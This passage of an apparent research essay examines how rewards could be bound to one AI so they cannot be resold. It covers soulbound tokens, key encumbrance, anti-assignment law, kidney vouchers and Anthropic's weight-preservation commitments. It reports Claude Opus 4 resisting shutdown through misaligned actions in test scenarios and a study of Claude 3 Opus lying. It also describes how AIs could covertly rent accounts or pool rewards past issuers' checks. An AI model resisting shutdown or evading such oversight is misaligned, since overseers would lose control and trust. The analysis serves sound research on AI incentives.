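Transferable identities have practical uses. A company that sells a customer service agent may want the buyer to receive the agent's record along with the software. ERC-7857, another standard in the survey, represents the agent itself as an NFT with encrypted model parameters. However, a reward issuer would have to treat each sale of an identity as a possible change of recipient.

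Evidence about the use of ERC-8004 is limited. Xia and colleagues examined 20 industry projects and found few that explicitly used the standard. One is PAN Network, which combines it with a payment protocol so that agents can find services, negotiate prices and settle bills. Of the 13 Ethereum standards they count as directly about AI or agents, only two were final, although they note that developers already use many drafts in working products. Even a large number of registrations or good reviews could mislead, since one operator can register many agents and have them review each other.

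The market for such identities may grow if developers adopt *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026), which was introduced in April and is still a draft. It "binds" an agent's identity to another object, usually an NFT such as a character from a collection. Whoever owns the NFT controls the identity, so selling the NFT transfers that control to the buyer. This is nearly the opposite of binding a reward to its recipient, because the identity is permanently linked to the NFT but the person or program controlling it can change.

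When an NFT determines who controls an agent, a change of control is harder to notice. The ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same when the NFT changes hands, so an issuer would have to track the NFT as well. Makeig has expanded the draft standard from three types of controlling object to eight, including ordinary accounts and the owners of smart contracts. The draft records which type applies but leaves the rules for exercising control to a separate contract.

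### The account has no fixed owner

A soulbound token's code ties it to an account, but nothing ties the account to a particular person or AI. An AI that wants to sell its soulbound hours can let the buyer use the account instead of transferring the token.

The obvious way to do this is to send the buyer a copy of the private key. But the seller can keep a copy and use the hours first, or sell the same key to someone else. The seller also takes a risk, because the buyer can take anything else in the account. Each has to trust the other, which makes such a deal unattractive to strangers.

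A smart contract can remove the need for trust by holding the token and giving each party access under agreed rules. Some standards permit this. When someone in the *FINAL EIP-5192* thread wanted to discourage it, another participant objected that an account may be a contract and that a standard should not prescribe how people use one. But an issuer can see the arrangement because an ordinary contract's rules are visible on the ledger, so issuers typically send soulbound tokens only to accounts controlled by an ordinary private key.

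Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) showed in *Liquefaction* that this precaution is not enough. Liquefaction is a working wallet that breaks what they call the single-entity address-ownership assumption. This is the belief that one person or organisation controls each account, because sharing its key would expose the owner to theft. Soulbound tokens depend on this assumption, as do loyalty points, votes, and tokens that investors must hold for a set period before selling.

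### What key encumbrance makes possible

Liquefaction uses key encumbrance, which places a private key inside a program that lets several parties use it under agreed rules. The program generates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps code and secrets from the machine's owner. Nobody sees the key, not even the person who set up the account. Users ask the program for a signature, and it signs only if the rules allow that user's request.

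The rules solve the problem of trust between buyer and seller. Only one party controls a given asset at any time. A seller that rents out access for a month can't use it during that month, cancel the deal early or sell the same access to another buyer. The renter loses access when the month ends, and can't collect signatures during the month to use afterwards because the program checks for this.

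The arrangement is hard to detect from outside. The program signs transactions with the account's ordinary key, so the ledger contains no direct evidence that someone else requested them. An issuer can see the transactions, such as an account booking an hour of work, but not that a renter requested them.

Austgen and colleagues list many uses, including renting proof that one holds a soulbound token and sharing a loyalty account whose rewards grow with spending. They also built a scheme for secretly buying votes in online organisations. It takes control of members' votes and pays the members automatically, so neither side can cheat. A similar program could let six AIs pool their hours without having to trust one another.

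Encumbrance also makes it safer to buy promises from other AIs, because sellers can no longer go back on the deal when a signature is enough to claim the reward. They can still report the deal.

The prototype adds little expense or delay. Deploying the main rules cost about five cents at October 2024 prices, and each later step cost well under one cent, on top of normal Ethereum fees. Under the strictest security setting, a transaction took about 17 minutes on average to clear before the account could send another. That delay would matter little to an AI booking human work for the following week. If the worker provides the hour to anyone who can sign for the account, the buyer gets almost all of its value, and k in the earlier calculation is close to 1.

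Renting would be less useful if the worker knew the recipient well and adapted the work to it. It is also riskier for the renter if the issuer replaces tokens after a lost key. A seller could rent out its account for a year, then falsely claim to have lost the key and ask the issuer to burn the token and create a new one in another account. The program can stop the seller from signing, but the issuer might still believe the claim.

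The security analysis also assumes that the trusted execution environment works perfectly. Austgen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. They still expect people to use key encumbrance, because blockchain services already use the same hardware to protect valuable secrets. Their wallet has a backup system because users could otherwise lose their keys if the ledger it runs on stopped working.

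### The Flashbots token

To test whether a real soulbound token was vulnerable, Austgen and colleagues worked with Flashbots, a blockchain company that had recently issued soulbound tokens to its employees. Flashbots agreed to issue one to an account the researchers selected, and they selected an account with an encumbered key.

At that stage, the program could not sign anything. It could only pass the key securely to a newer version of itself, which could have had any rules, including rules for selling access to the token. The researchers discussed this possibility with Flashbots but instead sent the key to a real Flashbots employee.

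The test showed that a company could issue a soulbound token to an encumbered account, and that someone could set up the account without first deciding how to exploit it. It did not show that people would pay to rent such a token. Because Flashbots knew about the experiment, it also did not show that the issuer would have been fooled. For the technical part, the researchers relied on their separate prototype, which includes working software for sharing soulbound tokens.

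### Proving that someone has the whole key

Austgen and colleagues recommend that issuers ask for a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has unrestricted access to the private key. An ordinary signature does not show this, because if an issuer asked an AI to sign a random message, a program holding an encumbered key could also sign it.

The proof has to show that no program can restrict the key's use. Trusted hardware can also provide this evidence. A program inside the hardware gives the user the key in readable form and produces a certificate that it has done so. The issuer checks the certificate before creating the token.

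Each key needs only one proof. Once a person has seen the key, they may have copied it, and no program can later show that it has the only copy. A buyer therefore couldn't be sure that the seller wouldn't use the account at the same time. An AI that wants to rent out its account safely therefore has to encumber the key from the start, and an issuer can prevent this by demanding the proof before it gives the first reward. After the experiment, the researchers planned to ask Flashbots' employees for this proof, to show that none of the company's soulbound tokens was still encumbered.

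Complete knowledge can also help people hide rentals. A wallet's owner has to convince a potential renter that the wallet controls a token, but if the renter could pass that evidence on, the issuer might revoke the token. A designated-verifier proof avoids this because it convinces only one person. Weyl and colleagues give the example of proving the statement "I hold this token, or I have Bob's key" to Bob, the potential renter. Bob knows that he did not make the proof, so he believes that the owner holds the token. Anyone he shows it to would know that he could have made it himself.

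That protection fails if Bob's own key is encumbered and he can show that its rules never allowed him to create the proof. A carefully designed wallet would therefore request a proof of complete knowledge from Bob before showing him anything. Issuers and sellers can use the same tool against each other, and whichever of them asks for the proof gains the advantage.

A proof of complete knowledge relies on the hardware that issues the certificate, so someone who can break that hardware may be able to fake the proof. The proof shows that at least one party has the key, but not which party or how many others have it. It also doesn't prevent deals between parties that already trust each other, such as AIs under one operator.

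Account renting is harder to rule out when the user is an AI. For a person, knowing a key is clearly different from leaving it inside a program that restricts its use. An AI is itself a program and may run inside protected hardware, where an issuer could not easily tell it apart from a program that rents out accounts. To remove the doubt, the key would have to leave the hardware in readable form. The AI's operator could then read it, and any copy of the AI's stored state could include it. Issuers therefore have to choose between proof that the key is unrestricted and hardware that keeps the key in one place.

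## Legal entitlements that cannot be assigned

Lawyers call the transfer of a right to someone else an assignment, so a non-assignable entitlement is a right that its holder cannot validly transfer. The code of a soulbound token can check who signed a request but not who benefits from it, whereas a judge can investigate both. If a contract entitles one named person to 10 hours of work a month and someone else is using them, a judge can read the emails, hear witnesses and decide that the holder broke the contract.

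The rules on assignment apply to people and companies, but they matter for AI rewards because a human trustee or a foundation could hold an entitlement on an AI's behalf.

### Clauses in contracts

Under US law, people can assign most contractual rights. A supplier whose customer owes it $10,000 can sell the debt to a finance company, and the customer then has to pay the finance company. Courts make an exception when transferring the right would significantly change what the other side has to do. For example, a tutor who agreed to teach one child does not have to teach a different one if the parents sell the lessons.

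The parties can also ban assignment in the contract, but the effect depends on the wording. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a clause that merely forbids the holder to assign its rights normally leaves a sale valid. The other party can sue the holder for damages but still has to perform for the buyer. If the clause makes any assignment void, the buyer usually cannot enforce the rights against the other party.

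In both cases, the person who owes the performance can object to the sale or allow it. Outsiders generally have no say. If one AI's representatives bought up the hours of five others, the representatives of the four remaining AIs could not enforce the ban unless their own contracts gave them that right.

Lenders dislike these clauses because many businesses borrow against the money their customers owe them. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with local changes, therefore overrides many of them. Under Section 9-406, a clause that forbids assigning certain rights, including the right to be paid for goods or services, has no effect. Once the customer receives proper notice of the assignment, it has to pay the new holder.

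Section 9-408 lets the holder of a right such as a licence or franchise offer it as collateral for a loan despite a clause forbidding assignment, but the lender cannot use the right or make the other party perform for the lender. The lender mainly gains a claim on the proceeds if the holder later sells the right with permission.

A right to money is therefore harder to bind to one recipient than a right to services. Suppose a developer owes a foundation $1,000 a month for work an AI has done, and their contract bans assignment. The foundation could probably still sell its right to those payments under section 9-406. If the developer instead owed 10 hours of human work a month, section 9-408 would at most let a lender take the right as collateral, and the workers would not have to do anything for the lender.

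### Spendthrift trusts and Social Security

In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. A spendthrift clause prevents the beneficiary from selling future payments and creditors from seizing them. Under the Uniform Trust Code, another model law for US states, the clause is valid only if it does both.

If the beneficiary sells next year's payments anyway, the buyer cannot make the trustee pay. The trustee may agree to send the buyer the money, but the law generally treats this as following the beneficiary's instructions, which the beneficiary can withdraw at any time. A buyer who pays for a year in advance takes the same risk as someone who rents an account that the owner can reclaim. The protection ends when the trustee hands over the money, because the beneficiary can then give it to anyone. Some creditors, such as a child to whom the beneficiary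 owes support, can often claim the money before then.

Congress has gone further for US pensions and disability benefits. Under 42 U.S.C. 407, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Assignment*, the right to a future payment "shall not be transferable or assignable, at law or in equity". Someone who buys a future benefit therefore acquires no right to it. Unlike a party to a contract with an anti-assignment clause, the agency that pays the benefit cannot waive this rule. Another law can limit the rule only by referring to it expressly.

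The statute also protects money that the agency has already paid. In *Philpott v. Essex County Welfare Board* (1973), a man on welfare in New Jersey had agreed to repay the board if he came into money. When he later received a lump sum in disability benefits, the board tried to recover its payments from the bank account where he kept it. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute still protected the money. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 79-4* lists the exceptions. The government can collect unpaid federal taxes from benefits, and individuals can enforce child support and alimony.

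Recipients can still spend or give away their benefits once they receive them, but they cannot commit future payments. A similar rule for human hours would make cornering riskier, because no court would enforce the other AIs' monthly promises.

### Why forbid a sale that both sides want?

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave the standard account of such bans in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They distinguished three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody can take it without paying a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the holder's agreement by paying a price a court or official sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer.

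"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives harm to third parties as one reason to ban the sale of an entitlement. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer. They could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but with many neighbours, each would prefer to let the others pay. Banning the sale may then be more efficient than relying on everyone to bargain. Cornering is a similar problem, since a sale of rewards may suit both AIs while harming everyone who later has to deal with the buyer.

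A liability rule might also prevent cornering while allowing harmless trades. The issuer could permit sales but let any other AI buy hours from a holder with more than 30, without the holder's consent, at a price the issuer sets. A buyer would then gain little by building up a large holding. However, the issuer would have to set a sensible price and would still need to know who really controlled the hours.

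Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) that the law can restrict transfer in part. It can limit who may hold a right, what the holder must do with it, and whether the holder may sell it or give it away. In many countries, for example, a person may donate a kidney but not sell one. A similar exception for gifts would be dangerous for AI rewards, because AIs with the same goals could pool their hours without payment. Votes are a closer model, since a voter may neither sell nor give away the right to cast one.

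### Food benefits sold for cash

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households a payment card for buying food at authorised stores. Exchanging the benefits for cash, known as trafficking, is illegal. So are some indirect ways of getting cash, such as buying bottled drinks, pouring them away and returning the bottles for the deposit. The US government regularly estimates how often people break the ban.

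The usual buyer of food benefits is a store. GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), an audit for Congress, gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges $100 to a customer's card and hands over $50 in cash. The government then reimburses the store $100 for food it never sold.

*The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021) estimates that people sold about $1.02 billion of benefits a year from 2015 to 2017, or 1.6% of the total. This was still the most recent official estimate in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025). It counts only stores whose violation the government explicitly classed as trafficking. The looser definition used in earlier editions gives $1.27 billion, or 2.0%, up from 1.5% in 2012–2014.

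The estimate starts with stores that looked suspicious, either to undercover investigators or in the transaction records. Wilson calculates how many of them trafficked, then weights the results so that the sample resembles the program's roughly 312,000 stores in type, ownership, volume of SNAP sales, and neighbourhood poverty and population density. Finally, Wilson assumes that small trafficking stores bought 90% of the benefits they redeemed and that large ones bought 40%.

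These percentages date from conversations with investigators in the 1990s. GAO found that the agency had never tested them and that the investigators had mostly thought them too high. The result depends heavily on them. Small stores account for 99% of Wilson's $1.02 billion, so if they had bought 45% of the benefits they redeemed instead of 90%, the national rate would fall to about 0.8%.

The rate could also be higher. A store that buys benefits only from people it knows may never look suspicious. The official figure for 2012–2014 was about $1 billion a year, but GAO found that the agency's own sensitivity tests gave a range of $960 million to $4.7 billion. The agency considered inspecting a random sample of stores but estimated that this would cost at least $11.5 million, compared with about $67,000 for the existing method. The official figure also leaves out sales that involve no store.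 The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018) notes that no standard rate exists for trafficking by recipients.

The same ban seems to work much better in some stores than others. Under the stricter definition, Wilson estimates that small groceries bought about 19% of the benefits they redeemed, and that supermarkets bought none. Investigators rarely examine supermarkets, and the 90% assumption inflates the gap, but a difference is plausible because a supermarket cashier cannot easily keep the profit. Whoever redeems a reward can help someone evade its binding, and for AI rewards that would be the human workers who provide the hours, or their managers.

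The discount sellers accept is less clear. Wilson estimates the amount of benefits sold but not the price, and GAO's $50 is an illustration. If sellers lose about half the value, many households have little reason to sell, since they would have to buy food anyway. The low rate of trafficking may therefore be due as much to the poor price as to the ban. An AI trying to corner human hours would offer other holders more than the hours were worth to them, so a ban of similar strength could fail much more often.

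### Buying the company that holds the right

Someone who cannot buy a right may be able to buy the company that holds it through a merger. Courts then have to decide whether the merger transferred the right.

In 1964, two glass companies, PPG and Permaglass, agreed to share eleven patents for heating and bending glass. Permaglass gave PPG an exclusive licence to its nine patents but kept the right to use them itself. PPG licensed its own two patents to Permaglass. The contract made Permaglass's licence "personal" and banned Permaglass from assigning it without PPG's consent. In 1969, Permaglass merged into Guardian, a windshield maker, and ceased to exist as a separate company. Guardian claimed the right to use all eleven patents, and PPG sued.

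The trial court ruled for Guardian because it found that Permaglass had not assigned anything. Permaglass's rights had passed automatically under the merger laws of Ohio and Delaware, and its business had continued within the merged company. Judge Lively (1979), in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Guardian Industries Corporation*, rejected this reasoning on appeal because the companies had chosen to merge, and a transfer that resulted from the merger was still a transfer. Federal courts had also treated patent licences as personal since at least 1852. If PPG and Permaglass had wanted an exception for mergers, they could easily have written one into the contract.

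Guardian argued that the right to rent a building survives this kind of merger even when the lease bans assignment. Lively replied that courts read such bans narrowly because of a long-standing policy against restricting the sale of interests in land, and that no similar policy applied to patent licences.

A Delaware judge reached the opposite result for a different type of merger. *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Gallardo, 2013) explains that the drug and diagnostics company Roche had acquired BioVeris, which was bound by a contract that banned assignment "by operation of law or otherwise". That wording seems to cover the kind of automatic transfer at issue in the PPG case. But Roche had used a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer merges a subsidiary into the target company. The subsidiary disappears and the target survives under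 new ownership.

Delaware's merger statute transfers property only from the companies that disappear in a merger. The judge therefore found that BioVeris, which survived its merger, had assigned nothing, just as it would have assigned nothing if Roche had bought its shares. The plaintiffs alleged that within months of the merger, all 200 of BioVeris's employees had lost their jobs, its Maryland facility had closed, and its customers had learned that its products were being discontinued. In 2011, the judge had thought that these events might make the merger equivalent to an assignment, but he ruled for Roche in 2013.

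The form of the merger mattered because a company that disappears has to pass its rights to someone else, while one that survives can keep them, even if it has lost its staff, premises and products. The two disputes also fell under different law, since federal law governs the assignment of patent licences. Some courts have disagreed with the Delaware approach. A federal court in California held in 1991 that a reverse triangular merger had triggered the ban on transfer in an Oracle software licence, and one in New Jersey followed it in 2012.

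The Roche case also shows that the outcome can depend on who objects. In 2014, after a trial, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' breach of contract claim. Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GMBH* explains that they had not shown that they were parties to the licence or entitled to enforce its limits on use. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC* (2015) affirmed that decision for the same reasons and did not rule on the merger question.

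A company that wants to prevent such takeovers can add a change-of-control clause, as PPG did for its own two patents. Permaglass's licence for these would end if a car maker or competing glass company gained control of most of its voting shares. The clause covers a reverse triangular merger because it applies when the holder's ownership changes, even if the licence hasn't moved. An AI reward would need similar protection, and it is harder to decide which holder survives when developers merge two models than when companies merge.

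### What a trustee could enforce for an AI

AI systems cannot hold legal rights today, so a person or an ordinary organisation has to hold the reward, as in Redwood Research's plan for a foundation. This could change if lawmakers created something like the proposed Algorithmic Corporation, a company through which AI systems could hold rights.

Suppose a developer signs a contract with a foundation, promising 10 hours of human work a month for the benefit of a named AI. If the developer doesn't provide the hours, the foundation can sue. The court would probably award money, since judges are reluctant to order anyone to perform personal services. The foundation could use the money to hire other people, if any were available.

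If the foundation tried to sell the hours to another AI's operator, an anti-assignment clause would allow the developer to refuse to provide them. The developer might also sue the operator for knowingly encouraging the foundation to break the contract. It could not sue the other AI, which has no more legal standing than the named AI. If the developer accepted the sale, the named AI could do nothing to stop it.

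Somebody other than the AI therefore needs the power to take the foundation to court. Trust law already has arrangements for beneficiaries that cannot sue. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an owner can leave money for the care of a pet, and the trust document or a court can appoint a person to enforce the trust. The code also allows some trusts for a purpose, with no human beneficiary, normally for no more than 21 years. That could be too short for Redwood Research's plan, which keeps most of the money in escrow until society is stable. Charitable trusts are exempt from the time limit and the state attorney general can enforce them, but it is uncertain whether a court would consider satisfying one AI's wishes charitable.

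An appointed enforcer could ask a court to stop the trustees from spending the reward on the wrong AI, make them repay the money, or remove them. The trust document would have to define the intended AI precisely enough for a judge to identify it. A product name might be too vague if the developer used it for several versions.

The AI's lack of legal rights also makes the reward harder to sell. Suppose AI A promises AI B to ask its trustees for whatever B wants. If A takes B's payment and breaks the promise, B cannot sue, so the two AIs would need to trust each other or find a technical way to enforce the deal. But if A keeps its promise, the trustees may carry out B's wishes without realising that the wishes are B's.

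The trustees could have discretion to refuse requests that seem to serve another AI. This would make A's promise less valuable to B, because A could no longer be sure of delivering what it had sold. It would also make the reward less valuable to A, which would have to trust the judgment of people it cannot sue.

Someone else could also gain control of the foundation. It usually has no shares to buy, but whoever appoints the trustees can decide how they spend the reward. A clause like PPG's could end the entitlement if another AI's operator gained control of the board. The AI would then lose its reward because of a takeover it may have had no part in, so a better clause might replace the trustees and leave the entitlement in place.

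## Goods that only the recipient can use

A personal-use good is a reward that has value only when the intended recipient uses it. Nobody has to forbid the resale of a dental crown, for example, because it fits only the patient it was made for. If humans could pay AIs in such goods, they would not need code to block transfers or a court to undo them.

Two tests for a personal-use good are that it is of little use to anyone else and that the recipient cannot sell what it helps produce. A watchmaker's prescription glasses pass the first test because other people see badly through them, but fail the second because the watchmaker can sell the watches they help repair. The crown passes both tests. For a good like the crown, k in the earlier formula, the share of a reward's value that survives a hidden deal, is close to zero.

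### Four candidate rewards

Computing time fails both tests. A processor can run any program, so an AI with 100 processor-hours can run a buyer's job as easily as its own. It can also sell the results of its own jobs, such as software or the answer to a hard calculation, and either kind of sale loses very little value.

The issuer could restrict what the processor time is used for. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, mentions anecdotal evidence that Anthropic's Claude models use freely given tokens to draw Mandelbrot sets, a kind of fractal. If a developer supplied processors only for drawing fractals, few other AIs would trade for the pictures. But the reward would then be limited to fractals, and the developer would be relying on an anecdote about what the model likes.

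An hour of a human's time fails both tests if the AI may ask about anything, because the AI can ask a question on a buyer's behalf or sell the answer to one of its own. The hour is harder to sell if it has to be about the recipient. For example, a researcher might spend it reading one model's old transcripts and discussing them with that model, and most other AIs would have little use for the conversation. But the model could still change the subject, and the researcher would again have to enforce a rule to prevent that.

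Developers could also grant an AI something it has said it prefers, but some of these requests could benefit other people and so be traded. Hardly anyone else benefits if the AI asks not to be run in abusive conversations, but if it asks for a donation to a charity, a buyer could have paid it to name the buyer's favourite. Developers could make that harder by recording a model's preferences before they offer it anything, and later granting only the preferences they recorded.

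Preserving an AI's own weights comes closest to a reward that only the recipient can use. While the file sits in storage, another AI can't use it and it produces nothing to sell. An AI that shares the first one's goals might still pay to have the file kept. An AI that doesn't care whether the first one survives could also benefit from controlling the file, by threatening to delete it unless the first AI obeys. Humans would therefore have to guard the storage even though nobody could resell the reward.

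If the ten AIs in the earlier example received only stored weights, six of them would have nothing to pool. They could still make deals over other things, such as money or silence.

### What Anthropic has offered its retired models

Anthropic has made public promises close to two of these candidates. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before that, a retired model's weights had no such public guarantee.

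Anthropic also promised to interview each model when it retires, record any preferences the model has about how the company develops and uses future models, and store the transcript with the weights. It did not promise to act on those preferences. It was considering further steps, including giving past models some concrete means to pursue their interests. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the commitments excellent first steps and said they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He also wanted Anthropic to find practical ways to keep old models accessible.

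Anthropic will store a model's weights even if the model behaved badly, so these promises do not reward cooperation. They might still give a model less reason to resist retirement, which is one of the purposes Anthropic gives for them.

The evidence that models value preservation is indirect. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when facing shutdown and replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario ruled those out, it did things that Anthropic calls misaligned. A model that objects to its successor's values may want to keep influencing events, and a model may also resist shutdown in order to finish a task. Storing its file would achieve neither aim. Anthropic does not report testing whether news of the commitment changed any model's behaviour.

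In a trial version of the interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made generally neutral comments about its own retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. Both requests were about other models or people, so granting them is weak evidence that a developer can reward a model by satisfying its preferences.

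Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the Claude website can still talk to the model and that developers can apply for access. The company did not promise the same for other models.

In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations where it answers people. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company promised to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand. They do not edit the text and have said they will rarely veto an essay.

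A newsletter's readership can benefit someone other than its author. Another AI with a way to reach Opus 3 could offer it something in return for publishing a message, and reviewers might not notice if the message resembled Opus 3's usual musings. Such deals seem unlikely with a retired model whose inputs Anthropic chooses, but a more capable AI in active service might have both readers and contact with other AIs.

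The interview is limited evidence of what Opus 3 wants, because the model agreed to a blog that its developer had suggested and nobody asked it to give anything up for one. Anthropic acknowledges that interview answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, a sceptically titled article in The Decoder, reports that the company also cited user demand and safety as reasons for the arrangement. Those reasons might justify the blog even if Opus 3 placed no value on it.

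### Evidence on what AI systems want

An experiment with the same model gives better evidence because it measured behaviour. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether letting Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do would stop it from lying to them. In some versions, an objection could also bring a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000.

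However, the offer of money changed the model's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This result is encouraging for personal-use goods, since a hearing is harder to resell than cash. But it comes from only one model, and the two offers may have worked equally well because what mattered was being able to object at all.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 20 language models had to choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also favoured what the paper calls leisure, meaning tasks whose ideal answers resemble what the model writes when left to write freely. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences,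 and training objectives did not explain many of the preferences observed.

Whether models have different preferences matters for binding, because a reward that appeals to most models has many potential buyers. Wang and colleagues found that different models shared many preferences. They tended to prefer technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to bad ones. Leisure may be more specific to the recipient, because each model does its own free writing, and one model's favourite subject may not appeal to another.

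*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with any result from a menu of choices. When a model has to answer with a single token, such as a letter, it gives each option a score u and chooses option i with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ).

Economists use the same formula for human choices, treating u as the value of the option. If the scores stay fixed, the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose a model picks fractals 60% of the time, a donation 30%, and a third option 10%. Adding a smaller, plainly worse donation should leave the odds of fractals to the original donation at two to one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that adding a clearly inferior option routinely shifted such odds. The models responded coherently to the economic content, but irrelevant features of the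 menu also influenced their choices. A developer who tested only one menu could mistake an effect of that menu for a preference.

### Kidney vouchers

A transplant programme in the United States has given rewards to named people on a large scale. *Vouchers for Future Kidney Transplants to Overcome "Chronological Incompatibility"* (Veale, Capron and colleagues, 2017) describes a 64-year-old judge who, in 2014, wanted to give a kidney to his four-year-old grandson. The boy would probably need one in 10 to 15 years, when the judge might be too old to donate. The judge gave his kidney to a stranger straight away, and his grandson received a voucher for priority if he ever needed a transplant.

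Such a gift can start a chain of transplants. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate but has an incompatible kidney. When one of these patients receives a stranger's kidney, their relative donates to another patient, whose relative can do the same. The judge's gift led to three transplants. Someone who redeems a voucher receives the last kidney in a later chain.

The National Kidney Registry, the nonprofit that runs the programme, offers two kinds of voucher. The registry's *Voucher Program* describes the family voucher, for which the donor names up to five relatives who do not need a kidney soon. Only one of them can redeem it. A standard voucher is for a person who expects to need a transplant within about a year, with up to five relatives as backups. CBS News' *Colorado transplant program offers new hope through national kidney voucher system* reports that Sherry Turner,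 who was not a match for her husband Dannie, gave a kidney to someone else. Dannie received a voucher and has since had his transplant.

Nobody may sell, barter or transfer a voucher, and it expires if the holder dies or becomes permanently ineligible for a transplant. It gives the holder priority for a kidney but does not guarantee one. Before the donor's operation, the registry records each holder's identity document, blood group and tissue type, and it checks them again when someone redeems the voucher. These checks prevent a holder from selling the voucher later. They would not catch a patient who paid a stranger in advance to donate and name the patient as a holder, so the donor must also declare that nobody has paid for the kidney.

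A voucher fails the first test because almost anyone who needs a kidney could use the holder's priority, so the programme needs rules and identity checks. The voucher does much better on the second test, since few people would sell a transplanted kidney that was keeping them alive. A reward for an AI could also combine a rule with a good that is hard to pass on after use, but tissue type identifies a person much better than any check can tell a model from an exact copy of it.

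By January 2021, 250 people had donated kidneys in return for family vouchers, and the chains they started had produced 573 transplants. Veale, Nassiri and colleagues (2021) report in *Voucher-Based Kidney Donation and Redemption for Future Transplant* that the donors had named 818 voucher holders. Six of the holders had redeemed their vouchers, and all six received a kidney 36 to 155 days later.

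Some of these donors might have given a kidney anyway. Veale and colleagues noticed that ordinary altruistic donation was falling as voucher donation rose. The National Kidney Registry's *100-Year Voucher Simulation* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024, altruistic donations without a voucher fell from 51 a year to 26, while family voucher donations rose from 118 to 314. The total doubled, from 169 to 340. Vouchers probably attracted new donors as well as changing how people who would have donated anyway gave, although the registry may have grown for other reasons.

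Binding each voucher to named people does not ensure that the registry can honour them all. Holders redeemed 112 vouchers in 2020 and 816 in 2024, nearly all of them standard. Over the same period, the number of chain-starting donors per redemption fell from 3.0 to 1.5. In all four scenarios of the registry's simulation, this ratio stays above 1 for the next hundred years, but the simulation does not yet estimate how long holders with blood group O would wait.

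Priority for some patients can also harm the rest without anyone selling anything. Ross, Rodrigue and Veatch (2017), in *Ethical and Logistical Issues Raised by the Advanced Donation Program*, considered the scheme ethical in principle but thought it needed work to be fair to people who do not take part. Ashlagi, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Priority and Externalities in Dynamic Matching*, modelled a system in which a share q of arriving patients has vouchers and each donor is compatible with any other pair's patient with probability p. A chain normally continues until it reaches a voucher holder. If q is at least p, waits for both groups are almost as short as possible. If q is less than p, too few chains start, and the queue of patients without vouchers grows without limit.

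A gentler rule mostly solves this. When a donor could end the chain by giving to a voucher holder, the kidney goes instead to another patient whose own donor can give to a voucher holder, if there is such a patient. In simulations, this rule greatly shortened the wait for patients without vouchers and only slightly lengthened it for voucher holders. Humans who gave cooperative AIs first claim on their time would similarly have to choose how strong to make that priority.

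### Why a specific reward is hard to test

The judge's motive is easy to understand, because people generally want their grandchildren to live. Developers have no such background knowledge about what an AI wants, and they know least about the rewards that are hardest to sell.

A reward that can be sold is worth at least its resale price to any AI that wants something money can buy. If the reward is too specific to sell, it has no such minimum value. Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that a model values drawing fractals at 20, and a 70% chance that it does not care about them. The expected value to the model is then only 6. The developers might not learn from the model's replies that the reward is worthless to it, since a model trained to be agreeable may accept it politely anyway.

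Researchers could learn more by making the model give something up to get the fractals. For example, they could let it choose between an interesting task and a tedious one, and offer the fractals only for the tedious one. If it picks the tedious task 20% of the time without the fractals and 60% with them, the reward has changed its behaviour. Repeating the offer with different wording and sets of tasks would help rule out an effect of the presentation.

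The developers could then make the same offer to other models. If those models also accept the tedious task in return for fractals, the reward has potential buyers. If only the first model accepts, the reward would be hard to sell, but there would also be less evidence that the model really wants fractals. It might just be responding oddly to the word "fractal", and a reward based on that response might stop working when the wording or the stakes change.

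## What the single recipient could be

Developers who test whether a model wants fractals offer them in one conversation and deliver them later. By then, the process that accepted the offer may have ended, while thousands of others run from the same weights. People who want to bind a reward to one recipient therefore have to decide what the recipient is. It could be a set of weights, a running instance, a character that appears in many instances, an agent with its own memory and tools, or a legal entity that AIs control.

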